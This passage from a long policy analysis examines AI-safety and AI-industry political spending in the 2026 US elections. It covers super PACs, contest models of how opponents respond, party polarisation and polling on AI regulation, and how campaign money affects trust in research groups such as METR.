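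Saturation may explain the unspent $20 million, but there are other possible explanations. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centre construction. If he is right, the industry's money had become a liability to the candidates it was meant to help. Pro-safety groups have less reason to fear that, because their position is popular. Leading the Future may also have kept the money as a threat, as Chamon and Kaplan's theory predicts, but it can't have been demanding much of candidates, since it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

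By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two main networks had spent roughly $60 million in total, so about $3 million had gone to these races. That was too little to show where returns in such races start to fall.

Bores's primary is more informative because it accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries. Public First spent about $13 million of that $21.3 million. If a super PAC can use at most $2 million well in a House race, which is the limit used in the high estimate, about $11 million of Public First's spending was too much. Subtracting that $11 million from the $44.4 million that pro-safety super PACs spent on all races leaves about $33 million, which is close to the low estimate of $30 million over two years for federal races. The calculation depends on the $2 million limit,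 but it suggests that the groups active in 2026 couldn't have used much more money well on elections without choosing their races better.

### Whether 2028 will raise the ceiling

The 2028 elections could make room for more money. Trump can't run again, so both parties will choose new presidential candidates, most of whom will need a position on AI. Persuading them to adopt a good one may be fairly cheap, since Leicht thinks it takes much less money to make politicians care than to elect them. Spending $5 million on work with each of ten candidates would add $50 million over two years, or $25 million a year. Advertising in the general election is a much worse use of money, because it changes fewer votes in presidential races than in races for lower offices, and the parties will already be buying a lot of it.

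New organisations could make a bigger difference. Guardrails Alliance had less than $400,000 in the bank at the end of June, according to Axios, and was running advertisements against several candidates by October. But attack advertisements are the easiest thing for a new group to buy, and winning a committee chair's trust takes longer.

If new groups doubled the high estimates for lobbying and advocacy staff by 2028, they would add $129 million a year. With the presidential work, the total would be about $500 million. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that donors start hiring in 2027 and that most of the new hires are good.

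Direct gifts to candidates could grow too, but only if more people give. Astral Codex Ten calculates that 1,000 donors giving $7,000 each would provide $7 million in hard money.

The industry also has reasons to spend more. Bores told NOTUS that $100 million was like a venture capital investment for AI investors, because their returns could be trillions of dollars. In *They Haven't Even Started Spending Yet*, the journalist Hamilton Nolan makes a similar point about rich people and companies in general. But a larger industry budget doesn't make each pro-safety dollar more useful, and in races where both sides spend, it may only raise the price of airtime.

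Both networks seem likely to return in 2028. Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future's remaining donors to regroup around a more partisan plan. According to Axios, Brad Carson of Public First Action has promised that no official who backs AI safeguards will stand alone, "not this year, not next year, not ever". Transformer's series on the 2028 elections describes many new campaigns to influence Democrats on AI.

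Trahan doesn't want to wait for the next president, and her timetable suits donors whose shares become available during 2027. They could fund staff, legislative drafting and tests of campaign messages that year. These cost little compared with a national advertising campaign, and without them much of the money that arrives in 2028 will probably go to the same few groups and races.

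## How opponents respond when AI safety donors spend more

If the AI industry matches every new dollar from safety donors, both sides could spend far more in 2028 than in 2026 and end up with the same laws. Economists call this kind of rivalry a contest. In the simplest model, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two sides that spend $20 million each have even odds, and the odds stay even if both double their budgets and spend another $40 million between them.

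The table gives the safety side's chance of winning, with and without help from public opinion.

| | Both spend $20 million | Both spend $40 million | Only the safety side doubles, to $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public is neutral | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Public support makes each safety dollar count twice | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Public support is worth a fixed $20 million of advertising | 67% | 60% | 75% |

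The richer side gains from spending more if its opponent can't or won't match the increase. A more popular side starts ahead but may lose ground when both sides spend more. If public support works like a fixed amount of free advertising, it matters less as paid advertising grows. Public support in AI campaigns probably works more like this, because voters' existing opinions and news reports about dangerous models don't grow with campaign budgets. Safety groups would then have a reason to keep spending low on both sides, even if they could afford more.

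### Fairshake and the value of a threat

If a group frightens its critics, they may not oppose it. Sledge describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, used its money in 2024 to punish critics and support friendly candidates in both parties. Its advertisements against Katie Porter didn't mention cryptocurrency. It also spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee.

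Fortune (2025) says Fairshake "played a role" in unseating Brown. He lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by 11, so he might have lost anyway. But the threat of such spending works if other politicians believe it defeated him. In July 2025, 102 House Democrats voted for a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Some of them liked the bill on its merits, and nobody knows how many voted for it because they feared being targeted.

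Threatening to spend against a politician costs little when the threat works, because the group doesn't have to spend the money. But threats lose force when a targeted candidate wins anyway. The next senator Fairshake threatens will know that Brown won in 2026 despite $64 million from cryptocurrency groups.

### How Leading the Future copied Fairshake

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025). Other early supporters included Ron Conway, a technology investor who gives heavily to Democrats, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

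The resemblance to Fairshake was deliberate. Fortune reports that Josh Vlasto, one of the new group's two leaders, was also Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. Like Fairshake, the group set up separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans. According to Hashim and Irwin, Chris Lehane, who was Tom Steyer's strategist in 2014 and had since joined OpenAI, helped found the group.

Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, but his defeat frightened few people because the winner also supported AI regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Leading the Future said nothing to celebrate the result. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a race for the Utah state Senate after campaigning against AI super PAC money. Axios concluded that challenging the industry wasn't proving politically toxic.

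A member of Congress could give in to Fairshake without constituents noticing, but giving in on AI meant publicly siding with an unpopular industry.

### Which side moved first

The AI industry was spending heavily on politics before Public First launched. The Campaign Legal Center dates the industry's heavy political giving to late 2024, when AI companies and their executives were courting the incoming Trump administration. Leading the Future followed in August 2025, and Public First launched a few months later to counter it.

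There was hardly any pro-safety election money in 2025, so it can't have provoked Leading the Future. Gizmodo reports that Greg Brockman told *Wired* he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. Quartz writes that super PACs tied to AI companies appeared as lawmakers showed interest in regulating AI.

Safety groups still contributed to the industry's reaction by lobbying for the California and New York bills, which gave a group that exists to prevent AI regulation something to oppose. But the industry was reacting to the prospect of laws, which would have worried it just as much if nobody had paid to promote them.

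The clearest counter-mobilisation of 2026 was by supporters of AI regulation in response to industry spending. Leading the Future's attacks helped Public First raise money, and super PACs that favoured regulation eventually outspent the industry's. In July, some OpenAI staff promised more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the super PAC that OpenAI's president had funded.

### What held the industry side back

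Leading the Future had said Brockman and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told The New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money never arrived. In May Brockman said he didn't agree with all the group's spending decisions. In June he told OpenAI's staff that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more.

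*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with the reversal, citing internal messages. Guardrails Alliance says pressure from outside the company helped too. Brockman's message supports Lovely's explanation, since he apologised to his colleagues and not to the public. An AI company depends on a few thousand people who could easily find work elsewhere, and many of them want regulation. Few industries that spend heavily on politics have faced such opposition from their own employees.

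Conway changed his mind more because of party politics. In October his adviser Jay Carney, a former press secretary to President Obama, said Conway regretted giving to Leading the Future. Conway had also broken with Fairshake in 2024, when its spending threatened Brown's seat and the Democrats' Senate majority. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future repeated Fairshake's mistake of courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan spending. *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* (Legum and Crosby, 2026) reports that the industry had recruited Carney to rebuild its ties with Democrats, which gave him a reason to publicise Conway's regret.

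Leading the Future then reported no donations for the third quarter. Building the Future, its new super PAC for supporters of data centres, also reported none, but it soon spent $400,000 in South Carolina, so it must have received money after the reporting deadline. According to Bot Mutiny, the network had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported $34 million in hand. Donors had little reason to give more while that money was unspent.

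Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in early October that the industry's campaign money clearly wasn't working. He didn't think spending more would make people like AI, and said the industry had to fix the problems that worried people, according to a Russian translation of the interview, ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). But he was talking about the industry's reputation, which Leading the Future's advertisements mostly didn't try to improve, and he was also trying to distance OpenAI from the group. So his remark is better evidence that OpenAI found the spending embarrassing than that the spending failed to influence votes.

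### Subpoenas and silence

Opponents can also respond through the courts. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. OpenAI used the case to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticised it, and NBC News found at least seven that had received subpoenas.

Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy brought his subpoena to his home in August, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. The subpoena was for information about Encode's funding and any links to Musk, and for private messages about SB 53, the California AI safety bill Encode was then promoting.

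OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind it. Encode had indeed filed the brief, so it was reasonable to ask about Musk's money, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

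The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, but they were expensive for small organisations. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI company watchdog The Midas Project, said insurers became unwilling to cover his group. A large company can put this kind of pressure on a group for much less than a congressional race costs. The subpoenas came before Public First existed, so a donor can't avoid this kind of response by staying out of elections. Paying for a group's lawyers and insurance would do more to protect it.

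Some alleged tactics were less open. QuitGPT, which campaigns against Leading the Future, lists allegations that the group funded a news site whose reporters were AI programs and ran a Twitter account posing as an activist who called for violence.

Politicians who don't want to offend either network can avoid the subject, and Leicht says congressional leaders have encouraged them to do so. This mostly helps opponents of regulation, because existing policy stays in place until legislators pass a new law.

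The advice doesn't seem to have lasted through the autumn. Three weeks before the election, Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's Democratic Senate nominee, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. By then the summer's incidents had made silence harder to defend, and pro-safety groups were attacking candidates Leading the Future supported. Leicht may have described a real fear that faded once AI became more prominent.

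### Whether the industry's money would come back

How much an opponent should spend depends on how much it could lose. Suppose the industry wants to maximise its profit, and stopping a law is worth a fixed amount *V* to it. If the safety side spends *S*, the industry's best response under Tullock's formula is to spend √(*V* × *S*) − *S*.

| Safety side spends | Industry's best response with $80 million at stake | Safety side's chance | Industry's best response with $1 billion at stake | Safety side's chance |
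|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $15 million | 25% | $66 million | 7% |
| $20 million | $20 million | 50% | $121 million | 14% |
| $40 million | $17 million | 71% | $160 million | 20% |
| $80 million | Nothing | 100% | $203 million | 28% |

When the industry has $80 million at stake, it responds to the first safety money by spending more, then gives up as winning becomes too expensive. When it has $1 billion at stake, it keeps spending more as the safety side's budget grows, so extra safety money helps much less. Raising the safety budget from $20 million to $40 million increases the chance of success by 21 percentage points in the first case and by six in the second.

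A strict law could easily put $1 billion at stake. Anthropic's share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so a rule that reduced that value by 0.1% would cost its shareholders $1.5 billion. By the same formula, an industry with $1 billion to lose would have spent about $166 million in response to the $44.4 million from pro-safety super PACs, but the industry actually spent $27.9 million.

One reason may be that no such law was close to passing in 2026. Another is that the companies disagree. Legum and Crosby report that in September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for regulation of all the leading US AI companies, and that Altman and Musk endorsed it. They point out that regulation could also let the companies coordinate without breaking antitrust law. Trump rejected the idea immediately. Most of Leading the Future's money had come from investors, including $50 million from Andreessen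 Horowitz. Investors can't count on the companies to help them fight rules the companies say they want.

AI executives and companies also gave $42 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, during the 2026 election cycle, and Meta set aside $65 million for state politics. The $27.9 million includes neither sum. A donor who looked only at Leading the Future's accounts could therefore think the industry was cutting its political spending when it was sending the money elsewhere.

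More safety money probably wouldn't be enough to get the industry spending on politics again. Safety donors spent heavily in the autumn of 2026, and Leading the Future's donors didn't respond. The industry would probably return if a costly bill had a real chance of passing. California's proposed tax on billionaires drew that kind of response in 2026, when one committee put about $377 million into fighting it.

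How opponents respond would also depend on the law being proposed. Companies have little reason to spend $100 million fighting an audit rule they already accept. But they and their investors would have reason to spend several times what they spent in 2026 to fight a licensing system that could delay their next model, or a ban on building it. Brockman's experience suggests that much of that money would come from investors, who don't have to face OpenAI's staff at work.

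## Whether large donations tie AI safety to one party

The cheapest way to stop an AI law is to convince one party that AI safety is the other party's cause. Once Republicans see it as a Democratic cause, their senators will block bills even if the industry's super PACs spend nothing. Safety donors could create that impression themselves if most of their money helps Democrats.

### How an issue becomes partisan

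Few voters have time to study audit rules for AI models, so many adopt the position of politicians they already trust, which political scientists call cue-taking. In the experiments in Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), students judged either a generous or a strict welfare programme. When Cohen didn't mention parties, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When he told them which party supported it, they mostly followed their party, even when that meant liberals endorsing the strict programme, and they believed they had judged the policy on its merits. For *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz analysed surveys of the same voters taken at several points in time, and found that people more often chose a politician first and then adopted the politician's views than the other way round.

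Party leaders gain little by supporting a cause whose donors mostly fund their opponents, and they can raise money by attacking it. The evidence for this effect is thinner, because donors also choose the party that already agrees with them.

Climate change is the usual example of how an issue can become partisan. In 1988 George H. W. Bush campaigned on fighting the greenhouse effect. In 1997 Gallup found that just under half of Republicans and just over half of Democrats thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about two-fifths of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought so, which means the gap opened mainly because more Democrats came to hold this view.

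Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2021) combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 with an analysis of news coverage to investigate why Republicans were sceptical about climate change. Their scepticism tracked what politicians said about climate in the news, and Democrats' statements mattered most. Republican voters seem to have been reacting against the other party as well as following their own. This weakens the case for a strategy that relies on prominent Democratic champions.

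Donors on the other side of the climate debate also helped divide the parties. Americans for Prosperity, which the Koch brothers founded, persuaded more than 400 office holders to pledge to oppose any climate law that raised government revenue. Justin Farrell's *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change* (2016) compared 164 organisations that cast doubt on climate change and found that those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarising material. But companies may have chosen groups that already wrote that way, and Farrell didn't test whether the material changed anyone's mind.

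The research offers much less evidence on donors who wanted climate action. Tom Steyer's $74 million for Democrats in 2014 came years after the parties had split, so it can't have caused the split, though it may have deepened it. Paying for bipartisanship didn't prevent the split. In 2008 a group founded by Al Gore ran an advertisement in which the Republican Newt Gingrich appeared beside Nancy Pelosi and called for action on climate. When Gingrich ran for president three years later, he called appearing in it the dumbest thing he had done in years.

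### What each party's voters think of AI rules

AI hasn't split voters the way climate did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports survey answers on whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. The gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, though still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. The center suggests that AI may be too new to have established party lines.

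Support for AI regulation is also growing. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans want more regulation, up six points from December 2025. The table below adds a Gallup survey quoted in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), a university poll reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), an AP-NORC poll from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), and *Trump and AI*, a September survey of 1,007 likely voters.

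| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 (Public Citizen) | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Vanderbilt, March 2026 (Axios) | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | It is very or extremely important for the US to lead in AI | 34% | 54% |
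| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% |

Question wording explains much of the variation. Republicans support AI safety nearly as much as Democrats when a question describes a rule, but less when it implies criticism of the current government or slowing down in the race with China. In a Politico poll, 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters especially wanted to stay ahead (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

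These polls used different questions, so they can't show a trend. Pew has repeated some of its questions, including one about confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. By February 2026, it was 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The reversal probably reflects the change of president more than changing views about AI.

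More worrying for donors, the parties have diverged on whether companies will use AI responsibly. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats doubted that they would. Two years later the figures were 53% and 65%. General concern has shifted in the same direction. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* shows that Republicans were the more concerned party by 13 points in 2023, but that the two were level by June 2025. In 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, The Washington Times (2026) reported. These results are consistent with voters starting to take cues from a president who favours the industry.

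Voters don't clearly favor either party on AI yet. Republicans had a small lead on the issue in a New York Times/Siena poll in September (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead a week later. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Republican voters don't seem to be firmly following Trump on AI either. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of them approved of his AI policy, 18% disapproved, and 42% weren't sure.

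### Which party the money helps

Nobody seems to have published a full party breakdown of donations by AI company employees. About a third of the money that Transformer traced from Anthropic employees to federal campaigns went to two Democrats, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. The party's total share is probably a good deal higher, since technology workers in San Francisco have favoured Democrats for years.

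Larger gifts are less one-sided. Tom Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC, more than Bores had received from all of his Anthropic donors. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at Anthropic until May, gave to both the Democratic and the Republican super PACs in the Public First network. Anthropic's employees also fund AnthroPAC, a committee that accepts up to $5,000 from each employee and is expected to support candidates of both parties. It had raised only $119,019 when Transformer counted.

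The spending of pro-safety groups has still leaned towards Democrats. Public First has favoured Democrats, and Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have mostly attacked Republicans. The groups disagree about whether this is a problem. According to Gage, Public First thinks both parties have to take responsibility for the issue, while the other two groups want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry.

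The industry's supporters are choosing a party too. In spring 2026 a new group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms, with the approval of Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Its directors include executives at Sacks's venture capital firm and a consultant who apparently oversees relations with Vice President JD Vance's donors (Irwin, Hashim and Ford 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). Another group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez urged Democrats to refuse the industry's donations. The parties could therefore divide over AI even if safety donors split their money evenly between them.

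### Republican voices on both sides

Sacks has presented AI safety as a partisan project. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit a company they are supposed to restrain. He said the company was using Democratic states to impose regulation that would hurt start-ups.

The charge has some merit. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, but it had already largely adopted the safety practices the law requires, so it had little to change. However, the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts the start-ups Sacks said he was defending. Sacks also has his own interests as an investor in technology companies.

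In September 2026 Sacks called the alarm about AI a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon had said that Anthropic itself was acting irresponsibly, so he would be an odd choice to speak for the company. Trump was also dismissing most concerns about AI as fearmongering that month (Hallas 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*). Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action makes it easy to repeat the accusation against any Republican the network helps.

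Other conservatives want their party to claim AI safety as its own issue. Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, argued two days after the midterms that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and could regain it by 2028 by writing Trump's AI accord into law (Spicer 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump in September. Hashim and Irwin report that House committee chair Brett Guthrie supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Steve Bannon appeared at the same conference on AI risk as Bernie Sanders that autumn (Janssen 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*).

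Spicer's plan would probably produce a weaker law than most safety groups want. But if the research on cue-taking is right, a law Trump could call his own would be the surest way to win over Republican voters. Groups trying to make AI safety a Democratic strength would find it hard to give him credit for it.

### Two readings of the November results

Public First tried to work with both parties, but the effort seemed to fail on the Republican side, where only Pete Ricketts won. Gage concludes that the bet on Republicans who distrust Big Tech "did not pay off this year."

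The Democratic wave may have hidden the strategy's value, since a network that backed Republicans in competitive seats was bound to lose most of those races. The four Republicans who lost had first won their party's nominations, which shows that Republican primary voters will accept a candidate backed by a safety group. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's network supported the Democrat who beat Public First's Republican, so that result is hardly evidence that voters punished a Republican for caring about AI safety.

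On the other reading, large donations can't win over Republican voters and leaders. Public First's advertisements in Republican primaries often praised candidates' loyalty to Trump. A candidate who wins that way has learned that loyalty to Trump matters, and may drop AI safeguards as soon as he objects. These candidates' nominations are weak evidence against this reading, because voters may not have known that the advertisements had anything to do with AI.

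Republican voters are probably not out of reach, since 73% of them put safety first in polls. Republican leaders are the harder problem, and election results are weak evidence about them. A better test will come in 2027, when Republicans who received the network's help have to decide whether to co-sponsor a serious AI bill. Those decisions should also be used to judge Public First Action's $15 million project to build support for safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia). If the members it helped stay silent, the pessimistic reading will be much more plausible.

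Supporting both parties can also drive away donors. The cryptocurrency industry and Leading the Future both lost Democratic donors after spending to help Republicans, and Public First could lose some of its own. Losing them is worthwhile only if the Republicans it helps can change the outcome of a vote.

### Whether a Democratic Congress makes partisanship affordable

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that Democrats now have less need to compromise. Writing the morning after the election, he thought they might end up with 56 senators and 261 House members. He expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, one that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need if they had those numbers and all voted together.

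| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Winning over four Republican senators is a modest target, and Hashim thinks the scale of their party's defeat will make some of them more willing to defy Trump. But Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split over AI because so many different kinds of Democrat won, and each Democrat who defects on the Senate vote means one more Republican is needed.

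AI safety also has limited influence within the Democratic Party. Environmental and labour groups have more voters and larger lobbies, and Transformer called safety advocates "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres, Sanders talked at length about extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. If Republicans were hostile, safety groups would have no other party to work with, and Democrats could leave rules on extreme risks until last.

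Getting Trump's signature is the larger obstacle. Democrats could use a budget bill to avoid the 60-vote rule, but Senate rules keep most regulation out of such bills, and he could veto that too. Attaching AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto, would make refusing harder but would still require Republican votes. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill because he hates losing and the companies are softening their opposition. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapprove of how Trump handles AI, which slightly supports Hashim's view (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But Trump doesn't have to respond to that disapproval, and a bill that Democrats present as a rebuke would give him a reason to refuse.

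A partisan law can last, as the Affordable Care Act has. It passed in 2010 without a Republican vote and survived repeal in 2017 by one vote in the Senate. But it had a Democratic president to sign it, and until at least January 2029 an AI safety bill supported only by Democrats could win votes in the House and still not become law. Donors who want a federal law sooner would do better to fund conservative organisations that Republican senators and the White House already trust than to back more Republican House candidates.

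## What political money does to the credibility of research and activism

A conservative organisation that accepts AI safety donors' money may lose Republicans' trust once they learn who funds it. Research groups run a similar risk even if they stay out of elections, because critics look at who funds them and what else those funders support. A donor who funds a protest movement can end up deciding what it demands.

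### How campaign money can discredit research

Some people who work on AI safety also fund political campaigns. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.15 million in gifts from six Anthropic employees to the network's super PACs. All except Dario Amodei had technical jobs. Curi's article about election spending names a donor from Redwood Research, the group OpenAI asked to help analyse the Hugging Face breach. It also mentions Coefficient Giving's long record of funding AI safety groups. A reader could easily conclude that the research grants and the campaign gifts are part of one operation.

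Hostile writers encourage that conclusion. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, counted more than $611 million in gifts to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations, according to a New York Post article quoted by Pixel Envy. It reported that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. Curi puts pro-safety election spending in the 2026 cycle at $48 million, so most of the $611 million probably paid for something else.

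METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, has become a particular target. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give evaluators such as METR the same access as an employee. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes METR as part of a self-reinforcing network of developers, donors, researchers and subsidised journalists. It also complains that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether the tests work.

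Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) and sorted the attacks on AI safety advocates into nine types, including criticism of METR. Every type became more common just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Accounts linked to the industry, its political groups and the White House posted or spread much of the criticism, though some critics had no known industry ties and a few were on the left. Johnston isn't a neutral observer, because he runs The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed.

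The timing suggests election spending didn't set off the attacks. Public First's super PACs had been advertising since the winter, but the criticism surged when AI safety suddenly had the public's attention and METR was about to gain influence. Campaign gifts mainly help critics who want to portray the field as partisan.

Other critics point to ties that would raise questions even if nobody in AI safety had ever given to a candidate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR admits some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works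 at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR but concedes there is no proof.

### Experiments on funding, advocacy and trust

Studies from other fields show that a funder's identity can affect how people judge research. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied the stated funder. Among the 269 who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the funder was a drug company as when it was the National Institutes of Health. Drug company funding lowered the doctors' opinion of rigorous trials as well as weak ones.

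Respectable partners may not restore credibility. John Besley and colleagues found in *Perceived Conflict of Interest in Health Science Partnerships* (2017) that people distrusted a research partnership that included a food company, and that adding other kinds of partner did little to reassure them.

Advocating a policy seems to hurt the credibility of scientists less. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. Some posts only gave information and others called for action. The scientist lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants.

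Supporting a candidate is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, and Floyd Zhang later tested the effect on 4,260 Americans (*Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*, 2023). Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less, and their requests for its articles on vaccines fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

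An AI research group can therefore probably support an audit law without losing much trust, but it should expect to lose some people's trust if it backs a candidate. None of these experiments tested the situation most AI safety researchers are in, where their funder supports candidates through a separate organisation. This probably reduces trust less than a direct endorsement does, because many people will never hear about the connection. But legislators' staff and rival companies, whose trust matters most, are more likely to hear about it than the public. Researchers could measure the effect cheaply by giving congressional staff the same test report with different descriptions of who funded it.

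### The congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruits and trains the fellows. Some worked for the House and Senate committees that would help write any AI law.

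Critics told Politico that the programme drew attention away from present harms, such as discrimination by AI systems, and towards speculative catastrophes. They also worried that it would encourage licensing rules that suited leading companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon denied promoting any particular policy.

Scientific societies had been paying for congressional fellows since the 1970s, and that December Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The companies had a more obvious financial interest in the result than Open Philanthropy did.

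The same month, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to the federal standards agency, which was planning to fund AI safety research. They complained that much of the field's work cited itself and lacked proper outside review. The letter is good evidence that legislators doubted the research, but they objected to its quality, so the letter doesn't show that they discounted it because of who paid for it.

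Horizon kept placing fellows in Congress despite the bad publicity. The grants were legal and Open Philanthropy had published them, but the episode shows that a donor can attract suspicion without spending anything on an election. Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, had made effective altruism's political ambitions familiar in Washington the year before, which probably added to the suspicion.

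### The charge that Anthropic funds rules that suit it

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of promoting fear to win favourable regulation, and some people outside the Trump administration agree. Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's super PACs, reports that critics think Anthropic is using Public First to promote policies that would help its business.

The policies Anthropic listed when it made its second gift only partly support this. Anthropic wants the government to be able to fine developers for unsafe practices and to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Those powers could hurt Anthropic badly. It also wants tighter export controls on chips and measures against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. Both would mostly hurt its Chinese competitors. A company might ask for all of these things because it sincerely feared catastrophe or because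 it expected to handle regulation better than its rivals.

This suspicion also hurts researchers who have nothing to do with Anthropic's lobbying. A test that finds a dangerous ability in a model strengthens the case for the rules Anthropic wants, so anyone who believes the accusation has a reason to dismiss the test. Anthropic's employees could weaken the suspicion by donating in support of a rule the company opposes.

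### Public First Action's unnamed donors

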